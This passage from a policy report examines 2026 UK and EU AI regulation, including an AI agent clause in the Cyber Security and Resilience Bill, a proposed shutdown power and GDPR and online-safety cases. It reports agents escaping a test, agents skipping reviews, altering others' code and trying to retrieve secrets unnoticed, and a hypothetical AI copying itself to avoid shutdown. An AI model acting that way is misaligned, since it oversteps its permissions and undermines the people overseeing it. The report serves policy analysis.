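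Ministers had some reason to worry about the US government's reaction, since most of the companies they wanted to regulate were American. But delaying the bill did not secure Britain's access to their models. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September 2026, although Britain had no AI law to object to. Copyright was a worse reason to wait, because a duty to let the institute test models does not depend on what AI companies owe copyright holders. Putting both in one bill meant that a dispute over either could delay the other.

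### A cyber security bill acquires an AI clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018 and was not written to regulate AI developers. According to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, those regulations put security duties only on organisations that deliver essential services, such as energy and transport, and on some digital services.

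The Bill would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. According to 10 Downing Street, it would also increase fines for breaking the rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

Parliament ran out of time to pass the Bill before the session ended in April 2026, so the government carried it over to the next one, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated proposed new clauses on 16 June. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page lists the version that went to the Lords with the date 17 June.

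The July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, made AI harder to leave out of legislation. By early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Such powers could have kept a dangerous model off the British market.

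The measures that followed on 12 October were milder. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how the Bill could help people understand and guard against loss of control and AI-enabled cyberattacks. The Bill might, for example, cover the reporting of near misses. He also announced plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and said the government would explore ways to verify companies' claims about how they develop and run their systems.

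The most concrete measure was a programme that used AI to defend the government's own computers. In two pilots, officials had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 participating departments. The programme makes government systems harder to attack whatever Parliament decides about developers, but it does not affect how companies build or release their models.

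Narayan told those companies, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but announced no power to stop a company from releasing a system whose risks it could not adequately control.

The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued since 2024 that testing needs legal force, including powers to compel access to models and to block a release. The October measures included neither power, and would do more to prepare Britain for an accident than to make developers prevent one.

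### What the clause would allow

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, and published accounts of it conflict. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an article in the online magazine *UnHerd*, describes very broad discretion for ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and penalise those that did not comply. *Cyber security*, an opinion piece by Miller for LBC, describes a much narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

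Miller's account is probably more accurate about when the power applies, because he quotes the trigger and his description fits the amendment's stated purpose. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. In the Commons, Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, and he said he might have to write to her. This also supports Miller's account, since an example should have been easy to give if the clause let ministers inspect any AI company.

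Smith may still be right about whom the government could question. She argues that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, both the model and its developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier. This is plausible because the Bill lets regulators extend it to suppliers on which essential services depend, and the developer often knows most about why an agent misbehaved. Finding the cause might also require testing the model. A foreign developer could therefore face British demands, but probably only after something had gone wrong and because of its connection to an essential service in the UK.

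On this reading, the clause would apply to some incidents involving AI and not to others.

| Event | Would the clause probably apply? |
|---|---|
| An agent managing a hospital's computers ignores its instructions and shuts down the booking system | Yes |
| Criminals direct an agent to attack the hospital | Unclear, because the criminals still control the agent |
| The hospital's defences stop an agent from copying passwords | No, because there was no incident |
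| A developer in California loses control of a model during a test | Not unless it affects an essential service in the UK |
| The hospital's hiring tool marks down foreign qualifications | No |

The second case matters because the government's main cyber security worry about AI has been that people will use it for attacks. The Bill's general rules would still require the hospital to report a serious attack, but the power concerning agents might not help the government question the developer of the model the criminals used. The fourth case resembles the Hugging Face attack, which Miller says many people regard as the reason the Lords added agents to the Bill, yet the clause could well not cover a repeat of that attack.

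Miller's main criticism concerns the third case. His company, HelmGuard, monitored its own agents and found them changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and bringing in outside software without approval. One tried to retrieve secrets from a live system, but the company's defences stopped it. These actions were often 50 to 100 steps into a task, where a person was unlikely to notice them. He writes that the Bill would let a company choose whether to report such a near miss. He also points out that the clause might not cover a company that never monitored its agents, because it would have had no oversight to lose.

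Miller's company has an interest in persuading businesses to monitor agents, but his point about near misses is sound. Aviation regulators learn a lot from planes that nearly collide, and Narayan had said the Bill might cover near misses. But a duty to report every odd action by every agent would leave officials with too many trivial reports. A better duty would cover only cases where an agent at an essential service tried to get around a security control.

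### What the clause leaves for later

The clause will have little practical effect until ministers make regulations under it. They plan to consult industry first, according to Telecompaper. The regulations could specify, for example, what companies must hand over and how quickly. Parliament can usually accept or reject such regulations but cannot amend them, so MPs will have limited influence over the details.

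Another government amendment would allow information to be shared abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States. British officials who investigated an American model could therefore still share what they learned with the US government and the EU.

Smith complained that the clause had received almost no democratic scrutiny because the government had added it at the last main stage for amendments in the Lords. She expected a debate on 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it, but MPs also discussed it later, apparently on 24 November. Still, the clause missed the line-by-line examination that the Commons gave the rest of the Bill, and the minister's trouble in finding an example suggests that it needed more scrutiny.

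The Bill was not yet law at the start of December. 10 Downing Street said the government "will pass" it and will table a further amendment committing ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services. Both Houses must agree on the same text before the King can give royal assent.

### Whether British rules would delay access

Smith's other objection is that Britain cannot risk putting off foreign developers. It has no independent company making the most capable models (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American group), so its businesses depend on American and Chinese ones. Defenders of computer systems need the newest models as much as attackers do. Smith gives the example of a flaw that someone had found that week, using OpenAI's tools, in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. If British companies get such tools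 late, they may learn of flaws after criminals have begun to exploit them.

She supports this with the GovAI study of delayed releases. But that study attributed the delays mainly to data protection law, so it is very little evidence about this clause. A duty to answer questions after an accident gives a developer no reason to postpone a British launch, unless it expects an accident or fears that the regulations will require far more.

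The objection is stronger against a law that required testing before release. A developer that had to wait a month for British approval might launch in the United States first, leaving British hospitals to defend themselves with older tools for that month. Whether the wait was worthwhile would depend on how often the tests led the developer to fix a problem. Parliament could reduce the delay by requiring developers to give the government access while they ran their own final tests.

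### Other powers that peers wanted

By the time the Bill reached the Lords, the government had abolished DSIT, which had drafted it, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had taken over. The government proposed 64 amendments and Lord Holmes, who has long campaigned for AI legislation, proposed 48, according to an article on Mondaq. He complained that some of the government's amendments would let ministers force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them.

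Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, proposed three amendments linked to statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. These were much closer to Kyle's 2024 plan than anything the government put in the Bill. The institute still relied on voluntary cooperation in November, after the government had added its own clause.

Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience to replace separate regulators for different industries. He thought the Bill's 12 sectors left out too much of the economy, so the office could also have recommended adding more. The government rejected a single regulator, a position consistent with the 2023 white paper, which also preferred regulators that knew their own industries. That argument is fairly good for water companies and hospitals, whose equipment has little in common, but weaker when they all use the same few AI models.

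### A "kill switch" and a ban

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment to the Bill with the support of 11 MPs, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would let regulations give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, in an AI security or operational emergency.

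Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes how a shutdown would work. Operators of British data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Ministers would give as much notice as possible, and operators could challenge the decision in the High Court. Operators would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before restarting.

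The government had not endorsed the amendment when Sobel proposed it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar power in the Lords. He called it a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

A shutdown power would be useful if a dangerous system were running in a British data centre. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, the campaign group behind Sobel's amendment, argues that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI without one. But the July attack came from an American company's systems, and switching off a British data centre would not have stopped it. The power also could not recall an open-weight model already copied to other countries. Shutting down a whole data centre could do serious harm if hospitals used it, so ministers would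 need to be able to stop one system and leave the rest running. Sobel's text allows for this by covering individual AI systems as well as whole data centres.

Sobel has also proposed an AI Security Bill, which would go much further. TechRadar, citing the BBC, reports that it would in effect stop the development of superintelligence, which no other G7 country has done. More than 70 parliamentarians have backed the plan, which is not a majority in either House. A backbencher's bill rarely becomes law unless the government gives it parliamentary time.

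The case for a ban is that regulators might not be able to correct a mistake. If nobody knows how to control an AI system far more capable than people, it is safer to prohibit building one than to test it once it exists. This argument does not depend on superintelligence being close, and the institute's doubts about current safety techniques support it.

Deciding what to prohibit is difficult in practice because a developer cannot know for certain before training whether a model will be superintelligent. The law would therefore need an earlier limit, such as a level of training compute or a score on a test of automated AI research. A limit low enough to be safe would probably stop some ordinary work, and a higher one might take effect too late. Britain also hosts little of the relevant training. A ban could apply to researchers in London, but its main effect would be to set an example for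 other governments, which would be much less useful if the researchers moved to California.

### Two committees ask for a new law

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes members of both Houses, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. It was concerned with severe risks to human rights from AI in general. A law covering only the few most powerful models would not have met its demand, because older models can also harm people, for example when a hiring tool rejects an applicant unfairly.

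The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused on what developers do. Its report *Guardrails for Growth*, published on 18 November, called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The committee calculated from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that good safeguards would help businesses trust the technology enough to use it.

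Former employees of AI companies told the committee about commercial pressure, and about contracts and financial arrangements that discourage people from speaking out. The companies said they would not release unsafe models. But as SCL summarises the evidence, each developer sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its own systems meet it. The committee identified ten gaps:

- no definition of unacceptable harms or of the level of risk that is too high
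- no statutory power to obtain access to models
- no independent checking of developers' safety claims
- weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment
- no compulsory, independently examined safety assessment before a high-risk system goes into use
- no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses
- no power to restrict or stop unsafe development and deployment
- weak safeguards for models that nobody can recall after release
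- inadequate rules on liability and compensation
- too little protection for whistleblowers

The clause in the Cyber Bill addresses only one or two of these. It might help officials investigate an incident, but it would not require developers to report near misses or open their models to testing before release.

The committee proposed a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. It would be able to require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. A significant change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

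The committee goes further than the EU in wanting safeguards to apply while a company is developing a model, whereas the Commission has said it will not apply the AI Act's rules during testing. A British regulator could therefore deal with a model that a company used only internally, if the company did the work in Britain. But companies train many models in the United States, and the regulator could only threaten to keep those out of the British market, which would not deter a company that does not plan to sell its model.

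Companies have been willing to show the institute sensitive models partly because it cannot punish them, so it makes sense to keep the regulator separate. Separation would not preserve all of that trust. If the institute's evidence could lead the regulator to block a release, a company's lawyers would treat the institute's testers much as they treat the regulator. But the new law would give the institute a right of access in exchange, which may be worth more than companies' goodwill after the events of 2026.

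Governments normally have two months to answer a committee's report, so a full reply was not due until January 2027. The government had already refused to create a single cyber regulator, and it had not promised a frontier AI bill in its October statement. The committee had also asked ministers to publish, within three months, their objectives for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The prime minister partly answered that request within two weeks.

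### Burnham's statement of 30 November

On 30 November Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, that humans must always retain control of AI systems. He had just received the institute's letter on AI research, and he warned of a "dangerous tipping point" if systems began to improve themselves without human direction. He had also spoken that weekend to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research.

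Burnham called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street set out the next day:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them
- independent experts can check how developers are managing the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

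The second and third guardrails largely overlap with the committee's proposals on reporting and independent checks. But the committee wanted duties in British law, while Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

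Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. An AI taskforce under Lord Vallance already reported to him, but a cabinet committee can settle disputes between departments and commit the whole government to a decision. This could help with a bill that affects security, trade and copyright, though he did not say the committee would produce one.

A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) added to the urgency. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though investigations were continuing. He ordered an inquiry into the cause and a quick review of every department's defences. The attack also exposed a gap in the Cyber Bill, and the government then promised to review whether the Bill's rules should cover services like the DWP's. ITPro reports that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks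 in November than in the previous six months combined, though some of the increase may reflect organisations paying more attention to AI's role in attacks.

Burnham hopes that the G20 will adopt the guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The G20 is a sensible place to try because its members include the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Burnham also offered other countries the institute's expertise, which could help governments without their own testers judge whether developers are keeping to an agreement. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. Even if every member accepted the Compact, a British regulator could not enforce it against a developer until Parliament passed a law allowing this.

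## How the EU and UK regulate harms from systems already in use

While governments debated new rules for model developers, regulators were already applying older laws to the same companies, though legislators had not written those laws with foundation models in mind. Data protection law controls what a company may do with information about people, and online safety law requires platforms to deal with illegal content. Pressure from regulators under these laws has sometimes led companies to change AI products within days, but formal cases have taken years or remain undecided.

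### Italy's case against ChatGPT

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as a person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. They must also tell people how they use that data. The law applies to any technology, so it covers a developer that trains a model on web pages that contain people's names.

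On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after press reports of the bug, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned at the end of April. By then OpenAI had promised to make its privacy policy more visible and to give EU citizens a form to opt out of having their data used in training, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports.

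The block got limited results in about a month. An opt-out form can keep someone's details out of the next model, but it does little about a model already trained on them.

The formal case took until December 2024, when the Garante announced a €15 million fine. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and did not properly inform users, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024). It also objected that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 breach and had no age checks to protect children.

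The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it for lack of jurisdiction on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main EU office in one country answers mainly to that country's authority, while a company with no EU office can face all of them. OpenAI had no such office at the time of the bug, but it set one up in Ireland in February 2024, before the Garante reached its decision. The Garante sent its file to the Irish authority to deal with any continuing breaches, but believed it could still punish the earlier ones itself. According to *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*, the court disagreed because Ireland's authority had become the lead regulator.

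The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, quoted in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, point out that the judge never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The ruling is therefore no evidence that training on scraped personal data is lawful, but it does show that a company can change its regulator in the middle of an investigation. Large American technology companies normally have an Irish office, so the timing does not prove that OpenAI was trying to escape the fine. But OpenAI did escape it, and three years after the bug no court had decided whether the company had complied with the GDPR.

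Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". This seems to leave out companion chatbots, since the Garante also fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in 2025. Even with that fine, the record is thin for a law that applies to every developer that trains on Europeans' data.

### When a model contains personal data

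A trained model is a very large set of numbers, and some developers argue that it contains no personal data even if its training data did. Hamburg's data protection authority took a similar view of large language models in July 2024. If this is right, the GDPR covers the training of a model and what people type into it, but not the model itself.

The Irish authority put the question to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024, the Board rejected any general rule that models are anonymous. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

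- someone extracting personal data about the people in the training set from the model
- a user obtaining such data through ordinary prompts, even by accident

When deciding whether a model is anonymous, authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from it. If a language model trained on a leaked staff list gave a nurse's home address when a user typed her name and the hospital's, that would be strong evidence that the model is not anonymous. A developer that claims anonymity should be able to show how it filtered its training data and how well the model withstood attempts to extract personal data.

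The Board accepted that a legitimate interest can justify training, but only if the interest is lawful and specific, the developer needs the personal data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The last condition depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data. Someone who posted on a public forum in 2009 probably did not expect a company to train a chatbot on the post, though the Board left this to be judged case by case.

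If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase part of the dataset or, in serious cases, the model itself. A vendor that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model must also make reasonable checks first, such as where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous after unlawful training, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's use. The authority could still punish the developer for the training, but the developer would keep the model.

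An order to delete a model is a stronger sanction than most regulators can impose, but it does not depend on how dangerous the model is. The GDPR would give no grounds for objecting to a model that helps people make weapons if its developer had trained it only on chemistry textbooks.

### The British position

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it. After a year of consultation, the ICO published its position on generative AI in December 2024. It concluded that legitimate interests was the only legal basis likely to allow training on data scraped from the web. A developer also has to show that it needs to scrape, because some publishers collect personal data openly and license it.

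The ICO was most critical of developers' secrecy. People usually do not know that a company has scraped their data, so they cannot object. A developer that tells the public little will therefore struggle to show that its interests outweigh those of the people whose data it scraped. The ICO also rejected the argument that a developer processes personal data only "incidentally" when it collects everything on the web, and said there was no AI exemption from data protection law.

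The ICO and the European Board interpret the law similarly, but in practice the ICO has preferred to get companies to improve. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap, which it thought had not properly assessed the risks of its My AI chatbot to children. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in 2024 without a penalty. This probably helped Snap's users more than a fine that a court later annulled would have, but it did not address the harder question of the underlying model's training data.

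### The Grok images

In late 2025, users of X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs to undress people on request. Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days, according to estimates in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Vergnolle (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that at least 23,000 images were child sexual abuse material in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The group extrapolated from a sample of sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, so some of the images might not meet the legal definition.

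British and EU regulators opened cases within a fortnight of each other.

| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Online Safety Act 2023 | Digital Services Act (DSA) 2022 |
| Regulator | Ofcom | European Commission |
| Opened | 12 January 2026 | 26 January 2026 |
| Main question | Did X assess the risk of illegal content, and handle reports of it properly? | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform? |
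| Maximum fine | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Latest position | Undecided in October 2026 | Undecided in December 2026 |

X moved faster than either case. By 15 January it had told Ofcom that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users said that the subjects had not consented (CNA, *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*). Regulators can pressure a company into making a quick commitment, but someone still has to check whether the company has kept it.

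In October 2026 Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law. If it has reasonable grounds to think so, it must first send X a provisional view and consider the reply. The EU case was also still open on 3 December. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 was for other breaches of the DSA, including deceptive design and poor data access for researchers, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

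The EU case depends heavily on a company's account of its own risks. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She argues that X should have covered Grok because it was either part of X's service or a closely related system. Her reading is persuasive, because a duty to assess risks would achieve little if a platform could leave out the feature that caused them.

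The DSA also applies to other uses of generated content. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta underestimated the risk of scam advertisements on its platforms, including AI-generated videos of celebrities recommending investments, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. Meta rejects the finding. If the Commission confirms it, Meta will have to deal with the advertisements, but the company whose model generated the videos has no duty under the DSA unless it also runs a service the law covers.

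### Chatbots and the Online Safety Act

The British law has a similar limit. It mainly covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with each other. When the Grok account on X publicly posted an image in response to a request, the image became content on a social network, and X had duties over it. The same image made with the same model in the separate Grok app might fall outside the Act, because no other users were involved. Ofcom said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone app because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots.

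A chatbot can still fall within the Act if it searches the web, lets users share what they make or produces pornography. Because coverage depends on the features around the model, a company could bring a chatbot under the Act or take it out by adding or removing a share button.

Ofcom nevertheless persuaded SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI, to change the standalone app. In January the company blocked images of real people in revealing clothes. It later stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. A teenager with a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, could probably get round the block on pornographic images. The company was also under investigation over X at the time, which may explain why it cooperated where Ofcom had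 no clear power. A small developer with no British business to protect might have ignored the regulator.

In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. In October Ofcom was still discussing with SpaceXAI how the Act applied to the standalone service. Other laws cover some of what the Act does not. Making a sexual image of an adult without consent is now a crime in England and Wales. A photograph of an identifiable person is also personal data, so the ICO opened its own investigation into Grok (CMS, *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*).

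### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The EU's rules on the uses of AI were due to take over much of this work in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed them six days before the deadline. Duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were delayed by 16 months to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices, were delayed by 12 months to 2 August 2028. The duties on GPAI models stayed in force.

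When the Commission proposed the law in November 2025, it argued that what companies needed in order to comply was not ready, and the final text gives the same reason. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards for high-risk systems, and member states were late in setting up authorities and inspection systems, so compliance had become a heavier burden than legislators had expected. The Commission first wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, with 2027 and 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so companies and the public know when the rules will begin.

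In November 2025, before the Commission published its proposal, more than a hundred rights groups and other organisations, including European Digital Rights, said the wider omnibus package, which also covers data protection, was a historic rollback of digital rights. They argued that the EU was cutting protections under pressure from industry and the US government and presenting the cuts as simplification. In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor made narrower criticisms, warning about the delay's effect on people's rights and opposing some of the cuts to companies' duties.

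The critics won some of these points. The Commission had wanted to end registration for systems that fall within a high-risk category but that their providers consider harmless. The final law keeps them in the public database, with less information. It also allows the use of sensitive data for bias testing only where "strictly necessary", a stricter test than the Commission had proposed.

The delay itself was the larger loss because, under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A vendor that launches a hiring tool for private hospitals in November 2027 might never have to comply if it makes no significant changes to the tool's design. The Commission could have set lighter penalties for the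 first year to help small vendors, which it rightly said would have found it hard to comply without standards. Instead, the delay affects the applicants whom these tools reject, who had no part in causing it.

The Omnibus does make it easier to test tools for bias. A company may need data on ethnicity to find out whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently, but the GDPR tightly restricts the use of such data. The Act had made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus extends it to the organisations that use those systems and to the developers of other systems and models. The language model's developer, the hiring tool's vendor and the hospital can now all run such tests, under strict safeguards, although the law does not require all of them to.

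### The ban on nudification systems

The Omnibus also added a ban that the Commission had not originally proposed. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban applies to providers who intend their system to make such material, as the operator of a "nudify" website does. It also applies to providers whose system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, if they have not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.

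The second situation is unusual for a law that regulates AI by its uses. The provider of a general image generator cannot avoid this duty by saying it intended the product for harmless uses, because the duty depends on what the system can do and how well its safeguards work. The safeguards must match the state of the art and account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them. This resembles the approach to GPAI models with systemic risk, but applies to a single, well-defined harm.

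The ban on using a system to make the prohibited material is narrower, because it applies only to a "deployer", and the Act's definition of that term excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity. If a pupil uses an AI tool to make a classmate appear naked in a photograph, the company that supplied the tool can face the Act's highest fines, but the pupil's conduct is a matter for criminal law.

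Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the first day of its ban, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, about a sixth of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the operators had known about it since July. The only site that seemed to have closed was subject to Estonian law, which suggests that the EU may have little power over operators outside its borders.

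The Commission therefore also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, which help people find these tools, what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times (2026). These requests rely on the DSA, so the new ban partly depends on the older law. Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a ban when it could have enforced the DSA more vigorously. Her question is fair in the case of Grok on X. But most nudification sites are far too small to count as very large platforms, and the DSA does not prohibit the tool itself. A ban on supplying the tools can in principle act before the harm is done. Virkkunen argued that removing images afterward is not enough, Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026) reports.

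### The order in which the AI Act applies

After the Omnibus, the main dates are as follows. National Law Review gives most of them in its guide to the Act.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, such as social scoring, and a duty to train staff in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
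| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for GPAI models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

The Commission designed the Act in 2021 around high-risk uses, but the rules for those uses will be almost the last part to take effect. The developer of the language model in the hospital's hiring tool will have had duties for more than two years before the high-risk duties apply to the tool's vendor.

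### Where the older laws stop

In the meantime, a nurse rejected by a hospital's hiring tool still has some protection. Discrimination law applies to the hospital. The GDPR also restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, and the nurse could make the same argument about a hiring score. The UK relaxed its version of this rule in 2025, though employers must still let people contest such decisions.

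Applicants can use these rights only if they suspect that something is wrong. Most people who do not get an interview never learn how the software scored them, and one rejection is weak evidence of bias. The high-risk duties would have made the vendor look for bias before selling the tool, so their delay matters even though other laws remain in force.

The older laws offer even less protection against a model that is good at cyberattacks. If criminals used one to steal the hospital's patient records, the GDPR would require the hospital to report the breach, normally within 72 hours, and an authority could fine it for poor security. The model's developer would have no such duty unless it was handling the records itself. Online safety law would apply only if the criminals posted the records on a platform. Regulators could enforce both laws fully without questioning the developer about the model's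 ability to carry out cyberattacks.

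## The dispute over present harms and future capabilities

Regulators with limited staff have to divide their time between present harms, such as a biased hiring tool rejecting a nurse, and future risks, such as an attack that next year's model might make possible. Researchers and campaigners disagree about how to divide it. Four positions have shaped the debate since 2023, and they overlap more than its tone suggests.

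### Acting before the harm

The first position is that governments should regulate the most capable models before those models seriously hurt anyone. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons.

**Dangerous abilities can appear without warning.** A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more training, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, have sometimes improved suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users also discover abilities after release, such as when some found that a model solved more problems if told to reason step by step.

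Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse. People find ways around safeguards, and whether a request is harmful may depend on facts the developer can't see. For example, the same persuasive paragraph could be used in a company memo or as propaganda.

Models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. The next month, researchers at Stanford used LLaMA to build a rough imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600.

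If this is right, rules for hospitals and police forces will miss some of the worst risks, because criminals who download a model will not follow them. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want governments to step in during development, while the company can still test the model, protect its weights or decide not to release it. They propose safety standards, a duty to register and report, and enforcement that might include licences.

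Bengio, Hinton and colleagues add in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) that some harms would be irreversible. If an AI system copied itself across the world's servers to avoid being shut down, fining its developer would not bring it back under control. They conclude that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

They also argue that tests can reveal a dangerous ability in a model but cannot reliably rule one out. They therefore want developers to carry the burden of proof, as aircraft makers do, by writing a "safety case", a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, with claims that others can check. They would give governments the power to halt development, and they call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

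The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports part of this argument. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. But the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it does not endorse early regulation.

The best objection is that nobody knows how likely these disasters are. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that no comparable past events exist from which to calculate the probability, and that experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. If the imagined harm is large enough, even a tiny estimated probability can seem to justify almost any restriction.

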